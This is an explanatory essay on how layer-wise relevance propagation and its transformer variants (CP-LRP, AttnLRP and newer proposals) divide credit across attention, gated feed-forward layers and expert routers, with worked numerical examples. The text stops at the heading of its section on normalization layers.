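# How reliable are gradient-free attribution rules for transformers with multiplicative interactions?

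## Relevance, transformers and what "gradient-free" means

Feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each piece of the input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to it. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Most readers would expect the plural "keys" to get a high score and "cabinet" a low or even negative one, since a singular subject takes "is".

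Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, is one of the older families of attribution methods. It passes the output score backward through the network, using a local rule for each kind of operation, until the score is divided among the inputs. The rule is obvious for layers that only add up weighted signals. But transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also multiply signals by each other and divide them, and these operations have several conflicting proposed rules, none of them obvious. Anyone who wants to use the resulting scores as evidence about why a model did something, as a safety auditor might, needs to know how much to trust them.

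Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, explicitly or implicitly, about things like what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction changes when someone changes a feature from outside. Most attribution methods compute something else, which is a causal effect only under further assumptions that people rarely state.

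### Where a transformer multiplies and divides

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers call the vector carried through the network at each token position the residual stream, because each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). An attribution usually starts from one logit or from the difference between two, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

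Attribution is straightforward for addition, because a sum is already split into terms, and for multiplication by a trained weight, because the weight is fixed and all the credit can go to the signal. It becomes difficult when the network multiplies two factors that both depend on the input, or divides by a value computed from the input.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, multiplies signals twice, with a division in between. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a match score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues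 (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write this as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV, where √d is a constant. Because of the division, each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. With match scores of 2 and 0, two tokens get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.5, although nothing about the first token has changed.

The feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately, contain another product in most current open models. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate input and a linear input, and outputs

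SwiGLU = Swish(gate input) × linear input,

where Swish(z) is z times a sigmoid of z, a smooth curve that is near zero for strongly negative z and close to z for strongly positive z. Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models use this form, and Gemma models use a close relative. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate responds to "a verb comes next" and whose linear input responds to the word "review". Without the expectation of a verb the neuron writes almost nothing, however strongly "review" is present. With it, the linear input decides both how much the neuron writes and whether it adds or subtracts.

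Finally, the normalization layers keep the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) rewrites LayerNorm as a fixed linear map followed by division by one computed number, apart from a constant offset. This form isolates the whole difficulty in that number, which depends on every component of the vector.

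### Relevance and the epsilon rule

Relevance is the quantity that LRP passes backward through the network. It starts at the output as the value of the chosen logit, and each rule specifies how to distribute it from a layer's outputs to its inputs. The rules are meant to conserve relevance, so that it has the same total in every layer and the input token scores add up to the logit. Achtibat and colleagues value conservation because it gives the scores a scale, so that a relevance of 3 can be read as a quarter of the total when the logit is 12.

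For a linear layer the standard choice is the epsilon rule. Let the layer compute zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ from inputs xᵢ, trained weights wᵢⱼ and a bias bⱼ. Each input then receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ,

which is to say, its share of the sum that produced zⱼ. Take two inputs, 2 and 3, with weights 4 and −1 and no bias. They contribute 8 and −3, so the output is 5. With that 5 as the relevance to distribute and ε negligibly small, the first input gets (8/5) × 5 = 8 and the second gets (−3/5) × 5 = −3. The scores sum to 5 again, and the minus sign marks an input that pulled the output down.

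The small number ε is there for the case where contributions nearly cancel. If they were 8 and −7.9, the output would be 0.1, and a single unit of incoming relevance would turn into 80 and −79. A small ε damps this and absorbs a little relevance in return. Biases absorb more. Add a bias of 5 to the example and the output is 10, of which the inputs still hold 8 and −3 while the bias holds the other 5. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as one more neuron, so that on paper nothing goes missing. But Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the relevances of the input tokens match the logit only if all biases are zero. (They suggest setting them to zero as a check on one's code.)

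Two other ways of scoring inputs give the same numbers here. Gradient×Input multiplies each input by the true gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate why the multiplication matters with an investor whose capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would return more in the second investment. But if the amounts invested are $100,000 and $1,000, multiplying each gradient by its input shows that the first investment contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000.

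Leave-one-out (LOO) is more direct. It deletes an input, runs the model again and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x without i). In the example with no bias, deleting the first input takes the output from 5 to −3, a drop of 8. Deleting the second takes it from 5 to 8, a drop of −3. Gradient×Input gives 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × (−1) = −3. All three methods agree here, and Ancona and colleagues prove that they agree for every linear model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this agreement as the reason for treating LRP as a faster stand-in for LOO in larger networks, where LOO has to run the model again for every token.

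Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just a Black Box* that LRP still reduces to Gradient×Input in nonlinear networks with piecewise linear activations, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), provided the calculation includes the biases. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so both methods pass back zero through an inactive unit, and an active unit has a slope of exactly 1. LOO can differ even in these networks, because deleting an input may switch a unit on or off.

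### What "gradient-free" covers

With smoother activations, LRP differs from the gradient. An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes all the relevance through. Ancona and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to applying the ordinary chain rule with the derivative f′(z) replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. The two can differ greatly, even in sign. At z = −2, the Swish curve is below zero and still falling as z rises, so its slope is about −0.09, while the ratio is about +0.12. Defenders of LRP see this difference as an advantage. Achtibat and colleagues argue that true gradients in deep networks are noisy, and that Gradient×Input attributions have low faithfulness as a result.

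A gradient-free rule, then, is one that does not use the model's true gradient. It does not follow that the software avoids gradients, and nowadays it mostly runs on them. Arras and colleagues prove, operation by operation, that one can compute LRP and its variant AttnLRP as Gradient×Input on a network that holds chosen terms constant. The device is a command in the PyTorch library, detach(), which leaves a term's value alone but makes the backward pass treat it as a fixed number. For an activation g(z), one writes

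g(z) = z × [g(z)/z],

and detaches the bracket. The output of the network is exactly what it was. The gradient through this step is now g(z)/z times whatever gradient arrives from above, and multiplying by the input z gives g(z) times that arriving gradient, which is the relevance of the output. The relevance has passed through unchanged, as the LRP rule requires.

Linear layers need no change, because Gradient×Input already reproduces the epsilon rule there with ε set to zero. Detaching the standard deviation makes a normalization layer linear. In a product, one can detach one factor, so that it receives no relevance (the frozen rule), or detach half of the whole product, so that each factor receives half (the half rule). This matters for transformers in particular, because the 2017 proof by Ancona and colleagues left out networks with multiplicative units, and they thought that rules for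 products would need custom code. Arras and colleagues also found that the detached version of AttnLRP runs 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast on BERT-base, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at every layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model failures on realistic benchmarks, builds its attribution graphs the same way, with a patched backward pass that handles many targets in one call.

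Researchers disagree about whether LRP and its variants count as gradient-based. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) classify AttnLRP as gradient-based, along with relevance patching (RelP), which uses LRP coefficients to score internal components. They describe both as manual modifications of Gradient×Input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) puts LRP and AttnLRP in a separate relevance-propagation group. Ancona and colleagues would call the epsilon rule gradient-based only for certain activation functions. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since nobody disputes what the methods compute. But the name "gradient-free" is slightly misleading for one step of AttnLRP, where it propagates relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues prove that the rule for this step is plain Gradient×Input on the softmax, so it offers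 no protection where the softmax's true gradient is misleading.

### A product has no natural division

The function f = ab shows the basic difficulty with multiplication. If a = 3 and b = 4, then f = 12. The gradient with respect to a is b, so Gradient×Input scores a at 3 × 4 = 12, and it also scores b at 12. The scores sum to 24, or 2ab, twice the output they are supposed to account for. Leave-one-out (LOO) has the same problem. Setting either factor to zero lowers the output by 12, so each factor scores 12, but setting both to zero also lowers it by only 12.

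No other formula can solve this problem. Each score has to be 12 to match the effect of deleting one factor, but the scores have to sum to 12 to match the effect of deleting both. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for any nonlinear model, one score per feature cannot match the effect of every possible deletion, because there are too few scores to record how the features interact.

Conservation requires the scores to sum to 12, but the function doesn't determine how to divide that total. The scores could be 6 and 6, 12 and 0, or 0 and 12. An equal split seems fair if a and b are both measured from zero, since they play the same part in the formula. But a might be a gate whose neutral setting is 1, which lets b through unchanged. The Shapley value, a standard method of fair division from game theory, is calculated by switching the two factors from their neutral settings to their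 actual values, once in each order, and averaging each factor's gains. With neutral settings of 1 for a and 0 for b, it gives 4 to a and 8 to b. With both neutral settings at zero, it gives 6 to each. Neither answer is wrong, because they compare the output with different baselines, and the choice of baseline is left to the user.

When an attention head copies information from an earlier token, an attribution rule can credit the value that was copied, the query and key that made the head attend to that token, or both in some proportion. A rule that freezes the attention weights credits only the value, for every prompt.

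### Forward methods and the yardstick of removal

Some methods trace contributions without sending relevance backward, but they also make assumptions about products. Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the results across layers. You et al. object that it ignores the values and the feed-forward layers, and Achtibat et al. add that its scores are not specific to any particular output. ALTI, by Ferrando et al., replaces raw attention weights with a measure of how close each token's transformed vector is to the attention block's output. Its successor, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit itself into contributions using a specially built second forward pass. Arras et al. note that ALTI-Logit treats attention weights and normalization scales as constants, much as the original extension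 of LRP to transformers does, and that it does not trace a feed-forward block's output any further back.

Removal methods such as leave-one-out (LOO) depend only on the model's outputs, not on how someone chose to break up its internal operations. For this reason, You et al. use LOO as their reference, and propagation rules are usually judged against removal. The comparison is imperfect because a text with part of it removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Removal is also too slow for routine use, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 extra runs, and scoring internal parts means repeating the process at each layer.

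### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Ferrando and colleagues call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its decision. A test of faithfulness has to specify an intervention, such as deleting tokens or swapping internal activations, and check whether the attribution agrees with what the model then does. An interpretation is plausible if it matches what a human reader finds sensible. A high score on "keys" in the opening example is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model relied on "keys". If the model had learned to predict "are" after any long noun phrase, the attribution would be unfaithful.

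Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge attributions by eye will favor methods that match their own expectations over methods that reflect what the network does. They give the example of a small image classifier applied to a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, where a person would look. Scoring each pixel by removing it alone gave a more scattered map. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the scattered map was more faithful at first, because its top pixels changed the output faster. Integrated Gradients did better only after about 20 deletions.

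## Rules for gates and attention products

### Two answers from recurrent networks

The problem of how to divide credit between the factors of a product is older than transformers. Researchers faced it when they applied LRP to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. An LSTM's gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much enters the memory, stays there and comes out. Each gate multiplies another number, the signal, which usually lies between −1 and 1.

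Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the gate nothing. If a gate g and a signal s multiply to produce a neuron with relevance R, then

R(g) = 0 and R(s) = R.

Later papers call this rule signal-take-all. It is a frozen rule because it treats g as a trained weight, which turns the product into an ordinary linear layer.

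They defended giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate by arguing that the gate already affects the result in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the next layer and little relevance comes back to the signal. This is correct, but it only explains how much relevance the signal gets. If one word closes the gate on another, the second word's score shrinks, but the first word gets no relevance through the gate for causing that.

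In an LSTM the first word has another way to earn a score, since every word feeds the signals as well as the gates. When Arras and colleagues explained a movie-review classifier's score for the class "very negative", the words "not" and "n't" got negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible" and positive relevance before "funny" or "good". So freezing the gates did not wipe out the effect of context. (They judged this by looking at colored sentences, which makes it evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.)

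Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, gave two further reasons for the rule. The first is that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The second is that the rule can be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that justifies many LRP rules. The method looks for a nearby point where the output is zero (a root), approximates the output linearly from there to the actual input, and credits each factor with its contribution to the change in output. An LSTM gate comes from a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero. Only the signal changes between that root and the actual input, so it gets all the credit.

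The half rule comes from reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) traces it to a 2018 paper by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, and states it as

R(g) = R(s) = R/2.

Ding and colleagues used a proportional rule in 2017, when they applied LRP to machine translation. It gives each factor a share in proportion to its size, so a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.1 get 90% and 10%. But size can be arbitrary. A network could carry the same signal at ten times the size and divide by ten in the next layer without changing its outputs, and the gate's share would drop to 47%. The shares would stay the same under signal-take-all or the half rule.

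One problem with signal-take-all is that someone has to decide which factor is the gate. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) describes a model that multiplies two branches, labeled "signal" and "gate", to produce attention weights. The paper argues that signal-take-all neglects this structure because both branches contribute to the weights, so the paper splits the relevance between them.

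### One gated neuron worked through

The gates in most current language models are of another kind. In a SwiGLU layer the gate is SiLU(z), which is another name for the Swish function, and the signal is the neuron's linear input. Relevance that reaches the gate crosses the SiLU unchanged, as it does with any activation function. This is LRP's identity rule:

R(z) = R(SiLU(z)).

Take a neuron with a gate input of 2 and a signal of 3. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Suppose the relevance to distribute is also 5.28.

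The slope of SiLU at 2 is about 1.09, so the output's slope with respect to the gate input is 1.09 × 3 = 3.27. Gradient×Input multiplies this by the gate input of 2 to get 6.54. For the signal, the slope is the SiLU's output, 1.76, and multiplying by the signal's value of 3 gives 5.28. The half rule assigns 2.64 each to the SiLU's output and the signal, and the identity rule passes the SiLU's share back to the gate input. Signal-take-all assigns all 5.28 to the signal. Setting either input to zero reduces the output from 5.28 to 0, because SiLU(0) is 0.

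| Method | Gate input | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Half rule and identity rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Loss from removing that input alone | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

Removing either input reduces the neuron's output to zero, so removal ranks the two inputs as equal. The half rule at least matches that ranking. Signal-take-all gives the gate zero credit, even though the neuron would output nothing without it. Gradient×Input credits the gate with more than the entire output.

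The identity rule matters more when the gate input is negative. With a gate input of −2 and the same signal, SiLU gives about −0.24 and the neuron outputs −0.72. Removing the gate input would raise the output to zero, so the gate input's contribution is negative. The half rule and identity rule together assign it −0.36. Gradient×Input assigns it +0.54 because SiLU slopes downward at −2.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the half rule from the Shapley value with both baselines at zero, and also from a Taylor expansion around the actual input instead of a root. For the product of SiLU(2) and 3, the expansion has two linear terms of 5.28 each, which sum to twice the output, and a remainder of −5.28. Dropping the remainder and rescaling the linear terms, or splitting the remainder evenly between the factors, gives each factor 2.64. With N factors, the same argument gives each one 1/N of the output,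 though software that multiplies them in pairs can produce a different split.

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore supports both rules, depending on where one expands. The 2019 argument for signal-take-all does not carry over to SwiGLU, because it relied on a gate that never reaches zero, and SiLU is zero at zero. If the gate input is 2 and the signal is 3, the nearest root is where the gate input drops to 0 and the signal stays at 3. Only the gate moves, so the same reasoning would give it all the credit. If the signal were 1 instead of 3, the nearest root would be where the signal is zero, and the credit would go to the signal instead.

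The argument from purpose, that a gate only controls the flow of the signal, is also weaker for SwiGLU. An LSTM gate can only let through some fraction of the signal, but SiLU has no upper limit, so a SwiGLU gate can amplify the signal severalfold. A slightly negative gate reverses the signal's sign.

The half rule is not necessarily right for every product. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to state space models (sequence models that keep a running memory, as LSTMs do), uses the half rule to split credit in the multiplicative gate and the identity rule for SiLU. But these models also update their memory with matrices that they compute from the current input, and *MambaLRP* freezes those matrices, treating them as if they were trained weights.

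### The attention rules

For an attention head, write Sⱼᵢ for the match score between the query at position j and the key at position i, Aⱼᵢ for the attention weight that the softmax makes of it, and Vᵢₚ for component p of the value at position i. The head's output is

Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ.

The simplest approach is to apply the epsilon rule to this product twice, once with the attention weights as the inputs and once with the values. This doubles the total relevance, because the full amount goes to the weights and again to the values. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this naive propagation does not conserve relevance in general. CP-LRP and AttnLRP correct this problem in different ways.

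CP-LRP comes from Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*. It freezes the attention weights, which makes the head a linear function of its values:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / Oⱼₚ, and R(Aⱼᵢ) = 0.

Arras and colleagues point out in their 2025 comparison that this is signal-take-all under another name, with the attention weight as the gate. Since no relevance reaches the weights, none reaches the softmax, the queries or the keys. (CP-LRP also freezes the normalization scales.)

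AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, combines the epsilon rule with the half rule. Leaving out the small ε, each value gets half of what it gets under CP-LRP,

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ),

and the attention weights get the other half,

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ).

The relevance of the weights then has to cross the softmax. Here AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion at the actual scores, which gives

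R(Sⱼᵢ) = Sⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ · Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)).

The expression in parentheses is the relevance that a token's weight received minus the share it would have received if the total were divided in proportion to the attention weights. A token with 88% of the attention and 100% of the relevance has a surplus of 12% of the total. The rule multiplies this surplus by the token's score.

Finally, the score is itself a product of a query and a key, scaled by a constant: Sⱼᵢ = Σₚ Qⱼₚ Kᵢₚ / √d. AttnLRP treats it like the value product, so that half of each score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key:

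R(Qⱼₚ) = Σᵢ (Qⱼₚ Kᵢₚ / √d) · R(Sⱼᵢ) / (2Sⱼᵢ).

The formula for the key is the same, except that it sums over the positions j that look at the key.

### A two-token head worked through

Suppose an attention head at the second of two tokens has match scores of 2 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the values are the single numbers 10 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881 × 10 = 8.81, which is the relevance to distribute.

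Under CP-LRP the first token's value gets all 8.81. The second token, whose query picked out the first, gets nothing.

Under AttnLRP, the first value and the first attention weight each get 4.40. The second weight gets nothing because it multiplied a value of zero. At the softmax, the first token's surplus is 4.40 × 0.119 = 0.52, and multiplying by its score of 2 gives 1.05. The second score is zero and gets zero. Of the 4.40 that went to the attention weights, only 1.05 reaches the scores, and the softmax absorbs the other 3.35. Half of the 1.05 then goes to the first token's key and half to the second token's query, so the second token gets about 0.52, or 6% of the output, for its role in setting the attention weights.

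Achtibat and colleagues defend the absorption by comparing it to a bias. A softmax with all its scores at zero still produces weights of 1/N each, which can't be attributed to the scores. In this head, zero scores would give weights of one half and an output of 5. Under AttnLRP's rules, this accounts for 2.50 of the missing 3.35. The remaining 0.85 is the error of the straight-line approximation, which they acknowledge also ends up in the hidden bias.

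The error grows as the head becomes more certain. Raise the first score to 8 and the weights become 0.9997 and 0.0003.

| Scores | (2, 0) | (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 8.81 | 10.00 |
| To the value, CP-LRP | 8.81 | 10.00 |
| To the value, AttnLRP | 4.40 | 5.00 |
| To the attention weights, AttnLRP | 4.40 | 5.00 |
| Reaches the scores, AttnLRP | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Loss from setting the first score to 0 | 3.81 | 5.00 |

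In the second case, setting the first score to 0 would halve the output, yet AttnLRP assigns the scores almost no relevance. The softmax has saturated, so small changes in the score barely affect the weights, and the local slope that AttnLRP relies on is close to zero. For such a head, AttnLRP behaves like CP-LRP with half the relevance missing. This failure is awkward because it is natural to ask why a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

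Achtibat and colleagues discuss saturation mainly for softmax functions outside attention. When a softmax stands alone, as at the model's final output, saturation can stop the flow of relevance entirely. They suggest preventing this by raising the temperature (dividing the scores by a larger number before the softmax), and they avoid the problem in their own experiments by starting from the logits. They argue that the value path avoids the problem inside attention, since half the relevance passes through it regardless. This preserves relevance for the token that the head copied from, but not for the query or the key.

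The softmax rule's attributions can also change when the head's behavior does not. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 1 to both scores, from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1, leaves the weights and the output the same. However, the rule now gives 1.57 to the first score and −0.52 to the second. The total is still 1.05, but it is divided differently among the tokens. This can happen in real models, since any component that all the keys share adds the same amount to every score in a row.

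### Earlier variants and exploding relevance

AttnLRP tolerates the loss at the softmax because earlier attempts to avoid it went wrong in a worse way. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to measure how far a translation model relies on the original sentence and how far on the part of the translation it has already written. This needs scores that work as proportions, so conservation was essential. They kept only positive contributions in ordinary layers. For the softmax they used a Taylor expansion, and they shared its constant term equally among the inputs:

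zᵢ = f(0)/n + xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Each of the n inputs then gets relevance in proportion to its zᵢ. (Their reason for keeping only positive contributions was that the heatmaps with negative ones did not look reasonable, which is again a judgment of plausibility.)

In the two-token head with scores of 2 and 0, the constant term for the first attention weight is 0.5, split equally so that each score gets 0.25. The first score adds 0.21 from its slope, and the second adds nothing. The second score therefore gets 0.25 out of 0.71, or 35% of that weight's relevance, even though the score is zero.

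Assigning relevance to a number that equals zero can produce huge attribution scores, because the epsilon rule then divides by that number plus a small ε. Suppose an attention score is zero because the components of its query and key contributed 3 and −3, and the score receives a relevance of 0.3. With ε at one millionth, the two contributions get relevances of about 900,000 and −900,000, which cancel in the sum but are useless individually. Achtibat and colleagues show that this can happen with the identity rule at the softmax, because that rule passes each attention weight's relevance straight to its score, even if the score is zero. Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule, and Ding and colleagues, who did not discuss the softmax separately, probably did too.

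Achtibat and colleagues tried both versions on Llama 2 7B with a question about the height that a 1922 Everest expedition reached. The relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4. The comparison changed only the softmax rule and kept AttnLRP's rules everywhere else, so it doesn't quite test the older methods as published. Voita and colleagues' positive-only rule, for instance, would divide by 3, not zero, in the example above. But Achtibat and colleagues also saw instabilities with the methods of Voita and of Chefer in preliminary experiments, so they left both out of their main comparison.

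Addition can also make relevance scores explode. Chefer and colleagues give the example of a skip connection, where a layer's output is added to the signal that bypassed it. If the two are e¹⁰ and 1 − e¹⁰, they sum to 1, and a relevance of 1 at the output is split into about 22,026 and −22,025. To prevent this, they rescale the relevance of the two branches so that each total lies between zero and the amount being split. In this example both branches end up with about 0.5, so the rescaling keeps the scores stable but hides the second branch's negative contribution.

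In an attention product, the same normalization has a simpler effect. Naive propagation assigns the full relevance to the weights and again to the values, and the normalization halves both. This is the half rule, used four years before AttnLRP, although Achtibat and colleagues object that the normalization does not conform to deep Taylor decomposition. The two methods differ after this step. Chefer and colleagues multiply the relevance of each attention matrix by the gradient, keep the positive part, average over heads and combine the results across layers as attention rollout does. The final scores are no longer relevances in the LRP sense, and they can't show evidence against an output.

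### Reasons to freeze and reasons to propagate

One reason to freeze attention weights is that gradients can be unreliable. Ali and colleagues argue that a transformer's gradient reflects the function only locally and so fails to identify what each input contributed, mainly because of attention heads and LayerNorm. In the saturated head above, for example, the gradient with respect to the scores is nearly zero, although the scores determine half of the output. Freezing the weights removes this gradient from the calculation. The function that remains is linear, so there is no dispute over how to divide the credit, and relevance is conserved apart from biases.

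CP-LRP's scores also have a clear meaning, since they explain what the model did given the attention pattern it computed. In the example, CP-LRP correctly attributes all of the head's output to the first token's value. But it doesn't explain why the head attended to that token, and the second token's score of zero is easy to misread as evidence that the token had no influence.

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP makes it impossible to study queries and keys, and that it reduces faithfulness. Their rule, AttnLRP, gives queries and keys nonzero scores, so one can look for the neurons and tokens that influenced a head. They report that results improved each time they replaced a frozen rule with AttnLRP's, first in attention, then in gated feed-forward layers, then in routers.

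Even so, the AttnLRP paper doesn't recommend propagating relevance through the softmax in every model. For vision transformers, where gradients are noisier than in language models, it suggests a slower softmax rule that keeps only positive contributions. If speed matters, it advises freezing the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and using AttnLRP's rules for the rest, because this made minimal difference to faithfulness on the standard vision models tested.

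I would be wrong to treat the two as a complete and an incomplete version of the same explanation.

AttnLRP gives relevance to the query-key scores by taking half of it from the values in every head. The values would lose half their relevance in a head that always attends to the previous token, just as they would in one that searches the prompt for a name. Most of the relevance taken from the values may then disappear in the softmax, as it did in the example.

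Results for "CP-LRP" also need care because the name covers several calculations. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. As far as they know, the first complete implementation for a transformer appeared in 2023. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated feed-forward layers or expert routers. When Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on models with these components, they extended CP-LRP by analogy, freezing the nonlinearity's output and sending all the relevance down the other path.

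### Expert routers

A router is another gate. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral 8x7B, each feed-forward layer contains several separate networks, the experts, and a small linear layer scores them for each token. The layer keeps the highest-scoring experts, applies a softmax to their scores, and adds up the experts' outputs with the resulting weights:

output = Σᵢ softmax(TopK(W x))ᵢ · FFNᵢ(x).

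The extended CP-LRP treats the router's softmax weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the experts' calculations. AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to the experts' outputs and half to the weights, then propagates the second half through the softmax to the router's scores. The arithmetic is the same as in the attention head. If two experts have scores of 2 and 0 and outputs of 10 and 0, the combined output is 8.81, and the router's scores receive 1.05 of that as relevance.

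Routers add a difficulty that attention heads don't have, because a router applies the softmax only to the experts it has selected. AttnLRP can therefore attribute the balance between those experts to the input, but not the choice of those experts over the others. Neither method's scores show when a small change in a token would have sent it to a different expert.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

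Newer methods have not settled on one rule. *Playing the network backward* describes attribution as a game in which two players trace paths from the output back to the inputs, one for positive contributions and one for negative. A neuron's relevance depends on how much weight the paths through it carry. For attention, the players follow the weights the model computed, which the paper calls an oracle and holds fixed, and the paths run only through the values. In the two-token head, this gives all 8.81 to the first token's value, as CP-LRP does. The paper states that the method explains the network conditioned on its attention pattern. On a vision transformer, a version that let gradients through the whole attention block located objects less well.

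*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) mainly addresses a software problem, which is that existing LRP tools need new code for each architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as addition, multiplication or softmax, and follows the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. That record doesn't store everything LRP needs. For example, an addition has a gradient of 1 whatever its inputs are, so PyTorch doesn't save them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder (a "promise") at such a step, continues backward until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing inputs, and then fills in the relevance. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 models, including Llama, Whisper and Mamba.

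For products and the softmax, DynamicLRP adopts AttnLRP's rules. The half rule suits this design because PyTorch's record of a multiplication doesn't label which factor is the gate, and signal-take-all requires that label. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size. The skip connection with e¹⁰ and 1 − e¹⁰ then gives about 0.5 to each branch. Chefer and colleagues' normalization produces the same result, which is stable but ignores the branches' signs. DynamicLRP is a general-purpose tool, but Lee and Millan Arias treated attention differently in their experiment with a vision transformer, where they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final attention product.

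*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the division of credit adjustable. The method starts with the target token's unembedding vector and propagates it backward through the network. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that reaches it. At each product, the method separates a content path (the values in attention, the linear inputs in SwiGLU layers) from a control path (the queries, keys and gates), and adds the two with weights that sum to one. It uses the ratio of output to input for the SiLU, as the identity rule does, and AttnLRP's expansion for the softmax.

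By default, the content path gets half of the relevance. In attention, this means one half for the value and a quarter each for the query and key. AttnLRP divides relevance the same way before the softmax absorbs some of it. Jantsch and colleagues measured this loss on 200 prompts about facts and found that the softmax absorbed about 2.3% per layer. At the input, the normalized gap between the sum of the scores and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Gradient×Input. A small loss per layer can therefore add up to most of the total, so treating a token's score as a percentage of the logit would be badly misleading.

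They also varied the weights, which is the most direct evidence so far on whether an even split is a good choice. On the factual prompts, scores for input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content and the rest on control. Scores for attention heads and neurons were best with only about 20% on content. They chose 50% as a compromise. No fixed rule for products could have been best for both kinds of scores, even with the same model and prompts.

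Jantsch and colleagues warn that, even with adjusted weights, their method discards second-order cross-derivatives, which describe how the effect of one factor depends on the other. They add that it may be less faithful where components interact strongly.

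## Rules for normalization layers

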